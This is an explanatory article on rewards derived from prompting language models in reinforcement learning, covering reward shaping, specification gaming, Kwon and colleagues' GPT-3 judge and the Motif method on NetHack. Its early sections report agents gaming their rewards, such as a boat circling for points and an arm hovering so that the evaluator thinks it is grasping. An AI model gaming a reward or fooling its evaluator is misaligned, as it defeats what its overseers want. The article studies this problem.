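# Reward Functions Derived from Language Models by Prompting

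## Reward functions and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Game-playing programs, simulated robots and chatbots all learn this way. For most of the field's history, people wrote the formula that computes the reward. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried describing the behaviour they want in ordinary language, giving the description to a language model, and turning its response into a reward, called a prompt-derived reward. The case for this method is that hand-written formulas tend to turn out badly.

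### A key, a door and a goal

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. In *Door Key*, a small practice environment from the Farama Foundation, the agent moves around a grid and must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent is, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. The observation is what the agent receives, which here is a seven-by-seven patch of squares and the direction it faces. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as turning left, moving forward, picking something up or toggling the door. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, which training changes. One attempt is an episode, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

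The reward function is the rule that gives a number to what the agent does or sees. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. At 0.99, the agent will wait a long time for a large reward, while at 0.5, rewards beyond the next few steps have little effect on its choices.

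Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the agent picks up the key at step 4, opens the door at step 9 and reaches the goal at step 14. A sparse reward function gives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the return is 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87. A dense reward function might also give 0.1 for the key and 0.1 for the door, which brings the return to about 1.06. The difference matters most when the agent fails. If it finds the key and then wanders until time runs out, the dense return is about 0.1, but the sparse return is 0, the same as it would get by spinning on the spot, so training can't favor the better attempt. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and seldom gets the key, opens the door and reaches the goal in one attempt, so an agent with a sparse reward may go a very long time without learning anything. The Farama Foundation's own rule is sparse (1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of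 the allowed steps used, and 0 for failure), and its documentation says that this sparsity makes the task difficult.

Rewarding intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and it is easy to get wrong. If the rule gives 0.1 every time the door opens, instead of only the first time, an agent that opens and closes the door until a 200-step episode ends receives about 4.0, nearly four times as much as one that heads straight for the goal. One mathematical fix is to assign every state a potential Φ and give a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′. If Φ is 0.1 with the door open and 0 with it shut, opening the door gives 0.099 and closing it one step later gives −0.1, and the two cancel exactly after discounting. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that shaping rewards without this form can change which policy is best.

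### Where the formulas go wrong

The goal of reaching a square has an obvious formula, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use the latter two as examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and note that the formula would have to take a robot's sensor readings as input. It is even harder to write a formula for the manner in which an agent should act. Anyone can ask for an agent that negotiates flexibly, but Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reward Design with Language Models* that there is no straightforward way to write a reward function for a "versatile" negotiator. The next user may want a stubborn negotiator, which would require a new reward function.

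Even when each aim has a formula, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 for every metre travelled and loses 100 for a crash. A car that crashes every 200 metres then scores higher than a parked one. If the penalty is raised to 100,000, even a car that crashes only once in 50 kilometres scores lower than a parked one. Designers mostly set these numbers by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote to researchers who had trained driving agents and learned how the rewards in eight publications were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

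Designers can also forget to include things in a reward function. Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The classic example comes from the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish a race, but players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

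Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour specification gaming, and had collected around 60 examples by 2020. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The fault lay in the reward function, since the learning algorithm did find a policy with high reward. A weaker algorithm might have missed that policy and looked better behaved, so the same careless reward function can become more dangerous as training methods improve.

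Hand-written rewards in current use have similar loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the study's authors, so their ratings alone would be weak evidence. But the team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable reward.

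### What people do when they design rewards

A reward function need not be a copy of what the designer wants. The designer judges a trained agent by some score F, such as the share of races it finishes, while the agent learns from a reward R. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states the designer's problem, following work from 2009 by Singh, Lewis and Barto, as a search for

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))]

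where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and E is the average over the luck of training. R may differ from F as much as it likes, provided that the agent it produces does well on F. The awkward part is A. In general nobody can compute it by inspection, so the designer has to train an agent, look at it, change the reward and train again.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design one for Hungry Thirsty, a game played on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning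 algorithm, its settings and a reward function, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or sated and thirsty or quenched. A reward of 1 for the two sated states and 0 for the two hungry ones would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from that sparse reward.

Almost everybody (97 per cent) shaped the reward anyway, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function that would have led a perfect learner to do something other than the task. Many of these failures did not show up in the easy layouts. The share of valid submissions was 83 per cent with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent with them in opposite corners.

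Most participants (83 per cent) made the mistake of ranking the four states by how good it would be to be in each. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and quenched, −0.35 for sated and thirsty, and 1 for sated and quenched. The ranking is sensible, but it fails when the rewards are added up over 200 steps. An agent that stands at the water and drinks forever gets 0.3 a step, while one that walks to the food risks thirst and a run of −1s, so the best policy is never to eat. About 30 per cent of participants remarked that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry and quenched would keep the agent at the water, yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for the same person gives 0.5 for that state and fails in the opposite-corners layout for that reason. By contrast, the best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto had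 found for a version of the game gives 1.0 for sated and thirsty but only 0.5 for sated and quenched, values that ranking the states by desirability would not produce.

The experiment also showed that a reward function that works well with one learning algorithm can work badly with another. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them submitted a reward function that scored 1,031 over the course of training with a standard algorithm, after trying one that scored 138,092 with the same algorithm. In a separate computation, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the resulting scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking,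 with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones).

The label "expert" overstates the experience of some participants, since a course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify and seven of the 30 were undergraduates. They also worked on only one game, under time pressure. Still, real tasks have far more than four numbers to choose, and they seldom come with an exact score for checking the result.

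### From formulas to descriptions

*Door Key* comes with the task description "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Its reward function doesn't use this description, but a prompt-derived reward would.

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and a prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue or answer. A zero-shot prompt only describes what the user wants, for instance by giving the sentence above and asking whether an episode satisfied it. A few-shot prompt adds some examples, such as three earlier episodes with the right answers. Neither requires retraining the model. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists this ability as in-context learning. Chain of thought means having the model reason step by step before it answers, which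 helps with problems that take several steps. A language model that is prompted to evaluate behaviour is called a judge. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also be a judge.

Researchers tried using language in rewards before language models made it practical. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that followed a list of written commands in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards. A network turned the current game frame and command into vectors, and the agent earned a bonus whenever the two matched. After 10 million frames it scored 500 points, while a standard agent scored none. Several systems from 2019 onwards also used language to shape rewards, by guiding the agent through intermediate tasks. Christiano and colleagues had meanwhile stopped using a written formula for the reward. They showed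 people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts these preferences, to supply the reward at every step. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They worked from a task description of one or two sentences, much like a prompt. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used a language model for some of these judgments. To train a chatbot, they had a model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a short list of written principles, and kept human labels only for helpfulness.

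Replacing the formula with somebody's judgement does not get rid of reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent, trained on human comparisons to grasp an object, that learned instead to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) explains that a reward model can also be accurate on its test data and still yield a poor policy, mainly because training drives the agent into situations unlike those in the data. A language model prompted to act as the judge is susceptible to both problems.

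There are four main ways to get a numerical reward from a prompt, and Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) test a version of each in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. The language model can give a verdict, for example by reading an account of an episode and answering yes or no, which code converts to 1 or 0. It can choose which of two observations shows more progress, and a reward model trained on many such preferences then supplies the reward. It can write a program that computes the reward from the state of the environment, an approach known as reward as code. Or a model can turn the observation and the written goal into vectors, and the reward is a similarity score that measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

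## Asking a language model whether an episode met the goal

The most direct way to get a reward from a prompt is to tell a language model what happened in an episode and ask whether it was what the user wanted. Cao and colleagues call this direct prompting. Kwon and colleagues proposed the idea and tried it on three kinds of game, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 as the judge.

### From an episode to a number

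The user describes the wanted behaviour once, before training starts. After an episode, a program builds a prompt from four pieces of text:

1. a description of the task, such as the rules of the game;
2. the user's aim, either put into words or shown through examples;
3. an account of what happened in the episode;
4. a question asking whether the episode satisfied the aim.

Only the account changes from one episode to the next. An agent produces states and actions rather than sentences, so a small program, the parser f, has to write it. The account may cover the whole episode or just the final state or action. A second parser, g, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the judge's reply and returns 1 or 0. In symbols, the reward for an episode e is

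r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + f(e) + ρ₄))

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₄ are the task description, the aim and the question, the plus signs join the pieces together, and LLM stands for the language model's reply. The learning algorithm treats r like any other reward. It adjusts the policy, the agent plays another episode, and the cycle repeats.

The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but someone has to write both parsers for each new task. If a reply contains neither "Yes" nor "No", the episode is not used for training.

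### One round of the Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject unfair ones. Suppose a user wants an agent to play second and reject any offer below 30 per cent of the sum, which is $3 out of $10.

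The prompt begins with the rules, followed by one example in which the proposer keeps $9.78 and offers $0.22, and the second player rejects the offer. The example includes a question about whether this outcome was desirable. The worked answer is that the second player should reject the offer because $0.22 is less than $3, so the outcome is desirable.

In one round, the proposer offers $0.79 and the agent rejects it. The parser f describes this in a sentence, and the prompt ends with the question of whether the outcome is desirable. If GPT-3 follows the pattern of the example, it compares $0.79 with $3 and answers yes, so the agent receives a reward of 1 even though it has won no money. If the agent had accepted, the correct answer would have been no and the reward 0. For an offer of $5.79, the correct reward is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. Over 10,000 training steps, an agent rewarded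 this way should learn to reject low offers and accept the rest without ever receiving the 30 per cent figure.

### Three experiments

To check the verdicts, Kwon and colleagues chose aims for which they could write down the true reward, and hid that reward from the judge. They measured labelling accuracy, which is the share of the judge's verdicts during training that agree with the true reward, and agent accuracy, which is how often the trained agent's behaviour is right according to the true reward. The table gives averages over the aims and over three training runs with different random seeds.

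| Task | Labelling accuracy, GPT-3 | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3's reward | Agent accuracy, baseline's reward | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation task, the baseline was a small neural network trained to predict the labels from the examples in GPT-3's prompt. In the matrix games, which used no examples, the baseline was GPT-3 without a statement of the user's aim. Results varied widely around the averages. For the negotiating agents, the standard deviation was 0.33 with GPT-3's rewards and 0.42 with the baseline's.

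In the Ultimatum Game, some imagined users rejected offers below 30 or 60 per cent of the total, some rejected unfair offers below $10 or $100, and one rejected anything but an even split. With ten labelled examples, the small network did about as well as GPT-3, because a single cut-off is easy to learn from ten cases. GPT-3 outperformed the network when there was only one example, followed by a short explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points on average, and the accuracy of the resulting agents fell by about 29.

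This is because a rejected offer of $0.22 is consistent with a limit of 30 per cent, 60 per cent or almost anything else, whereas the explanation includes the figure $3. The prompt doesn't explicitly include the user's rule, but the explanation nearly reveals it, and the small network could not read the explanation. So this experiment mostly tests whether a language model can infer a rule from a remark and apply it to new cases. That ability is useful because users would find it easy to supply a remark, but it is much weaker than the ability to infer someone's standards from their choices.

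**Matrix games.** These are the textbook games of game theory, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which each of two players picks one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. Here the agent picked one of the four joint outcomes. The aims were well-known concepts, so the prompt could name them without examples:

- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs;
- equality, the same payoff for both players;
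- Rawlsian fairness, the best payoff for whoever does worse;
- Pareto-optimality, where nobody can gain without the other losing.

The prompt also asked GPT-3 to define the concept and to reason step by step. GPT-3 defined three of the four concepts correctly and Rawlsian fairness only partly. Naming the aim raised labelling accuracy by 48 points over the baseline when the payoffs were in their usual places in the table. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, the gain shrank to 36 points. The shuffled games were no harder to work out from the prompt, so the drop suggests that GPT-3 was relying partly on its memory of famous games, as the researchers suspected. They had also tuned the wording of the prompt on one of the four games, Battle of the Sexes, which may have slightly inflated the result.

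**Negotiation.** In *DealOrNoDeal*, two players, Alice and Bob, divide books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Alice was the learning agent, and Bob was a fixed opponent. The prompt gave three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation, but didn't define the desired style. Under the true definitions, a versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice, a stubborn one keeps repeating the same proposal, a competitive one gets more points than Bob, and a push-over gets fewer.

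Each agent's style was clear in its negotiations. In one negotiation, both players valued the only hat at 7 points. The competitive Alice insisted on the hat and all three balls, and won 10 points to 3. The push-over Alice let Bob have the hat and lost 3 to 10. The stubborn Alice asked for the hat and one ball five times in a row, then for the hat alone, and the negotiation ended without a deal. Across all the test negotiations, the competitive agent finished an average of 2.9 points ahead of Bob, and the push-over finished 2.9 or 3 points behind.

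Agents trained on GPT-3's labels were right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 84 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. The true reward's score isn't an upper limit here, because agents trained on the true competitive reward ended more of their negotiations in disagreement. A disagreement leaves Alice and Bob tied at zero, which counts as a failure. The small network needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3 did with three.

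### Why accurate labels and good agents can come apart

In the matrix games, GPT-3's labels were only 61 per cent accurate but the agents were 88 per cent accurate, because a game can have several correct outcomes and an agent needs to aim for only one. In the version of Chicken that the researchers used, the four outcomes give the two players payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the first three are all Pareto-optimal. If GPT-3 labels only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal, it misses two correct answers and its labelling accuracy falls, but an agent that aims for (2, 2) is still correct. Having several correct outcomes also explains how agents could reach 54 per cent when GPT-3 had no information about what the user wanted. In Chicken, for example, a random choice of outcome is Pareto-optimal three times out of four.

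The opposite happened with the versatile style. About 70 per cent of the training episodes were not versatile, and the small network answered no 96 per cent of the time. Its labelling accuracy was similar to GPT-3's, but the agent trained on its labels was much worse. In 100 episodes, 30 of them versatile, the network would answer yes to about 4. Even if all 4 answers were correct, it would miss 26 versatile episodes and still be 74 per cent accurate. A network that always answered no would be 70 per cent accurate, but the agent would learn nothing from it because every episode would earn the same reward.

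Let t be the share of good episodes that the judge rewards and b the share of bad episodes that it rewards. A good episode receives t on average and a bad one receives b, so the agent's push towards good behaviour depends on t − b. For the judge that always outputs no, both are 0. In the 100 episodes above, t is at most 4/30, or about 0.13. Labelling accuracy combines t and b with weights set by how common good episodes are, so it can be fairly high even when t − b is close to zero.

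Kwon and colleagues saw a similar gap when they replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. In the negotiation task, GPT-2's labels were 24 points more accurate than the small network's, but the agents trained on them were nearly 3 points less accurate. GPT-2's labels were only 15 points less accurate than GPT-3's, but its agents were 49 points less accurate, so anyone choosing a judge by labelling accuracy alone would have expected much better agents.

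### Ten users and their own styles

All the aims in these experiments had short definitions that a programmer could have turned into a reward function directly. That made the results checkable, but it also meant that a language model wasn't strictly needed. A pilot study came closer to the intended use. Ten people each chose or made up a negotiating style, such as "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious". Each person picked three negotiations out of ten, said whether Alice had shown the style in each, and explained why. Kwon and colleagues put these answers into the prompt and trained one agent with them and another with every yes and no reversed.

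The users then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated how well each matched their style, from 1 to 5. The agent trained on their own answers averaged 3.72, and the reversed one averaged 1.56. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), so the users' examples did steer the agents. But an agent trained to be rude is an easy comparison for a polite one. The study had no neutral agent, such as one that simply played for points, so we can't tell how much the examples improved the agents.

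### One yes or no per episode

The experiments don't show whether the method works on longer tasks. Two of the three games last a single step. Negotiations could run to 100 steps, but Alice had already learned from a dataset of human negotiations, so some of her early episodes showed the wanted style by chance. An untrained agent in *Door Key* would almost never reach the goal, so the judge would correctly answer no almost every time, and the reward would be as sparse as the Farama Foundation's, with no credit for a near miss. Kwon and colleagues suggested using the probabilities that the language model gives to its possible replies as a graded reward, but did not try it. They found that their judge was fairly robust to changes in the wording of the prompt.

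One remedy is to ask the model more often. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, used a language model to judge every fourth step of a simulated robot arm. A program described the arm's movement in words, using coordinates from the simulator, and the model could query the distance between any two objects. Its answer, "good move" or "bad move", added 1 or −1 to the environment's own reward, which was 100 for completing the task. After equal amounts of training, the arm pushed buttons successfully in 70 per cent of attempts with this feedback and 42 per cent without it, and took an umbrella out of a stand in 69 per cent with it and 26 per cent without.

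Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so an arm could earn no more than 25 points for good moves, and finishing the task always earned more than prolonging the episode. The comparison still favours the language model, because the baseline had only the sparse reward for success. The program already knew the distances, so a hand-written bonus for moving towards the object might have helped as much.

Frequent queries are also expensive. At one query every four steps, a training run of 200,000 steps needs 50,000 replies. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) describes a cheaper method. GPT-4 reads text descriptions of whole episodes in a simulated kitchen and lists the steps that helped with the task. A small model learns to reproduce these judgments, then provides the feedback during training instead of GPT-4.

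More verdicts also mean more chances to be wrong. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, tested language models as judges on 256 single steps from a game much like *Door Key*, without training an agent. The player had picked up the key or unlocked the door in 171 of these steps. When the prompt named these two subgoals, the largest Llama 3 model tested recognized only half of the achievements but wrongly approved just 3 of the other 85 steps. When the model had to generate the subgoals itself, it recognized 96 per cent of the achievements but wrongly approved 66 of the other 85 steps.

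Its accuracy rose from 65 to 72 per cent, but t − b fell from about 0.46 to 0.19. The second version would do even worse in real play, because an agent achieves nothing on nearly all of its steps, and the judge would reward most of those steps. Some of the judge's approvals may have been reasonable, because the models often proposed subgoals such as walking towards the key, which the human labels did not count.

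### Richer feedback from people and from judges

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) calls the yes-or-no verdict an information bottleneck. In its method, a person watches the agent cross a grid and writes a comment such as "Go above the clock". GPT-4o only translates this judgment into labels, by working out which squares the comment refers to and marking each as good or bad. A reward model then learns from the labels. Unlike a verdict on a finished episode, a comment can refer to places the agent has never been.

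The 26 participants had to guide an agent along a ten-step path that only they could see, with four comments per attempt. At first, many wrote comments that GPT-4o could not interpret, such as telling the agent to follow the grey path, and none of the agents learned the exact path. When participants had two paragraphs of advice on how to phrase comments, 25.5 per cent of the agents learned it, about the same as the 25 per cent for agents that received the true label of every square they visited. Even with the advice, only about 71 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were correct. Agents trained on people's choices between two routes never learned the exact path, though four choices provide very little information.

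Direct verdicts have since moved on to much longer tasks. Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and researchers usually reward them with a hand-written check of the final result. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, replaced the check with a judge. It first reduces the episode to a written timeline, then looks up individual screenshots when the timeline leaves something unclear, for up to eight rounds. The judge is a fairly small model that learned from the output of larger, prompted ones. It scores the episode as a whole and also classifies every step, and the reward is

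R = S + 2 × (average step score)

where S is the score for the whole episode.

Across two starting models and three groups of tasks, agents trained on this reward had a success rate on held-out tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on the hand-written checks, with a standard error of 1.15. The result is more impressive because those same checks were used to measure success. On the training tasks, the agents trained on the checks did better, so they seem to have learned more that was specific to those tasks.

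Finer rewards may add little to a plain yes or no from the judge. In a comparison on presentation-editing tasks, the hand-written check led to 30.4 per cent success on held-out tasks. A plain yes or no from the judge raised this to 35.9, a graded score gave 33.6, and a graded score with step scores gave 38.8. Repeated runs differed by about 2 points, so the last figure may be no real improvement on the plain yes or no. The verdicts themselves have more room for improvement. On a set of 278 deliberately difficult episodes, 31 per cent of those that the judge passed were failures according to the human labels. The figure for a human expert who judged the same episodes was 20 per cent.

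## Learning a reward function from a language model's comparisons

A yes-or-no verdict at the end of an episode gives no credit for partial progress, and having a language model grade every step is slow and expensive. Learning a reward function from comparisons helps with both problems. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of short descriptions of game events, then trained a reward model on its choices. The language model made about 500,000 comparisons before the agent started training and none afterwards. Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, 4,000 for every comparison, and the same comparisons were used for several tasks.

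### NetHack and its messages

Klissarov and colleagues tested their method, also named Motif, on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player descends through more than 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then must carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, notes that a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps and that people can need years to master it. Agents are usually trained with the game's own score as the reward, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached.

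NetHack suits a judge that reads text, because the game displays messages about events. Messages such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" appear on 10 to 20 per cent of screens. Klissarov and colleagues used them as captions, which are short texts that the judge reads in place of the raw observation. In most other environments, somebody would have to write a program or train a model to produce captions.

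### Half a million comparisons

The messages came from agents that were still learning the game. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent on the game score for 1 billion steps with each of ten random seeds, and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. This produced about 10 million observations from agents of very different skill, from which they drew 500,000 pairs. The pairs don't include the agents' actions or rewards.

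The judge was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In a preliminary check, it correctly described NetHack's Amulet, monsters and permanent death, whereas FLAN-T5 XXL described the game as a first-person shooter. For each pair, the researchers prompted the judge to recall information about NetHack and its goal, analyse both messages, and then name the better one. The prompt also included a sentence favouring agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs, and changing that sentence changes the reward.

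The judge could also answer "none". In one sample reply, it compared an empty message with "It's solid stone.", which appears when the player bumps into rock, and declined to choose because neither message indicated progress. In another, it preferred a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet to the one about solid stone. The choice was sensible, but part of the reasoning was wrong, because the judge took the staircase up as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon.

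A program searched each of the language model's replies for its choice. If it found none, it asked the model once more, and it discarded the pair if the second attempt also failed. About 90 per cent of replies were usable. In 5 to 10 per cent of pairs the two messages were identical, and the program recorded "none" without asking the model.

On the project's code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that 100,000 comparisons take about 72 hours on one graphics card of the time, so the full set would take about 360 hours. A single training run of 2 billion steps produces at least 200 million messages. Judging them at the same rate would take around 144,000 hours, or more than 16 years, on one card.

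### Turning choices into scores

The judge only chooses between messages, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which also works for ranking sports teams by their results. It gives every item a score r and assumes that the chance of item a beating item b is

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

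If "You descend the stairs." has a score of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a score of 0, the chance that the judge prefers the first message is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. Scores of 12 and 10 would also give 0.88, because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 4 gives 0.98, and equal scores give 0.5.

The reward model is a small network that reads a message letter by letter and outputs its score. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, which is large when the scores disagree with the judge:

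- if the judge chose a, the loss is −log P(a beats b);
- if it chose b, the loss is −log P(b beats a);
- if it answered "none", the loss is the average of the two.

If the first message scores 2 and the second scores 0, the loss is 0.13 when the judge chose the first and 2.13 when it chose the second, so training changes the scores much more when they disagree with the judge than when they agree. If the judge answered "none", the loss is 1.13. That loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so each "none" moves a pair of scores closer together.

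These scores measure how consistently the judge prefers one message to another, not exactly how much better the preferred message is. Suppose the judge always prefers finding three gold pieces to finding two. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, even though one extra gold piece hardly matters. In practice, the "none" answers, the comparisons with other messages and the limited training keep such gaps from growing too large.

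The highest-scoring messages mostly make sense to anyone who has played the game. They include "The door opens." and "You descend the stairs.", along with messages about pushing a boulder, discovering a hidden door and killing various monsters. Messages near the bottom include "Unknown command 'M'.", "You collapse under your load." and several about kicking a pet. Oddly, "It's a wall." and "The black naga hatchling bites!" also score highly. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

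### Making repetition worthless

The agent does not receive these scores directly. They first go through three steps, which turn out to matter a great deal.

The first step is to subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Without this step, every message might give the agent a positive reward, or every message might give it a negative one. Next, any message that scores below the median gets a reward of 0. Klissarov and colleagues did this because the judge makes mistakes, and small differences among dull messages are mostly noise. But this means the agent can no longer learn what to avoid. Kicking the kitten has one of the lowest scores, but after this step it gets a reward of 0, the same as bumping into rock.

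The last step is to divide the reward by the cube of the number of times that the same message has appeared in the current episode:

r_int(m) = r̂(m) / N(m)³ if r̂(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r̂ is the normalised score of message m, N is the number of times m has appeared, including this one, and ε is the median. The table shows the reward for a message with a normalised score of 1 as the agent repeats it.

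| Appearance in the episode | Reward | Total so far | Total without the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.125 | 1.125 | 2 |
| 3rd | 0.037 | 1.162 | 3 |
| 4th | 0.016 | 1.178 | 4 |
| 10th | 0.001 | 1.198 | 10 |

The total never exceeds about 1.202, however long the agent continues. The hand-written bonus for the door in *Door Key* made it worthwhile for an agent to open and close the same door until time ran out. With the cubed count, that agent would earn almost nothing after its second try.

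The count applies to the exact wording of a message. Opening a second door elsewhere in the dungeon produces the same "The door opens." and so earns an eighth as much as opening the first, although it may be just as useful. Killing a newt, a gecko, a grid bug and a cave spider produces four different messages, each of which earns its full reward. If each message scored 1, these four kills would earn 4, while killing four newts would earn 1.178. This preference for variety comes from the researchers' formula rather than from the judge.

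When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, training on the game score failed. The judge ranked messages about armour and weapons highly, since picking up equipment is usually good play. But in this task's version of the game, the agent had no action for using these objects, so it got stuck in loops, pursuing things it could never do. Other exponents and thresholds made little difference. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, found something similar with a reward based on the similarity between a message and a written goal. This reward did well on several NetHack tasks with a bonus that accounted for repetition, but failed completely without one.

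The count alone is not enough, however. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving every message a value of 1, without a judge, and this was not competitive with Motif.

### Training on the score, the judge or both

The reward from the judge is an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from outside the task. The environment's own reward is extrinsic. The agent learns from a weighted sum of the two:

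r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_ext

For the game score, both weights were 0.1. In the other tasks, α₂ was 10, and the environment gave a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. Reaching the goal therefore added 500 to the sum, while the first appearance of a message with a normalised score of 1 added 0.1. With weights like these, the judge's reward matters mainly before the agent starts reaching the goal. If α₂ is 0, the agent receives only the judge's reward.

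Agents trained only on the judge's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both got the highest. The combination worked best when the two rewards had about equal weight. As the researchers gave the score more weight, results fell back towards those of agents trained on the score alone.

The agents' style of play helps explain why. The agent trained on the score goes down the stairs as fast as it can, because each new level immediately raises the score and contains gold, but it soon meets monsters it is too weak to fight. The agent trained on the judge's reward kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. The agent trained on both eventually goes down too, and dies sooner than the one trained on the judge's reward alone, but by then it fights better and has collected more gold and points. All three used the same learning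 algorithm, so this is a case where a reward function R that differs from the designer's measure F leads to a higher F.

The prompt partly explains the result, because one sentence in it asked for agents that maximize the score and gave three ways of doing so. When the researchers deleted that sentence, agents still did well, though not as well. The score is also a doubtful measure of skill at NetHack. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay on the easy levels and collect points indefinitely by surviving and killing monsters, without getting closer to winning.

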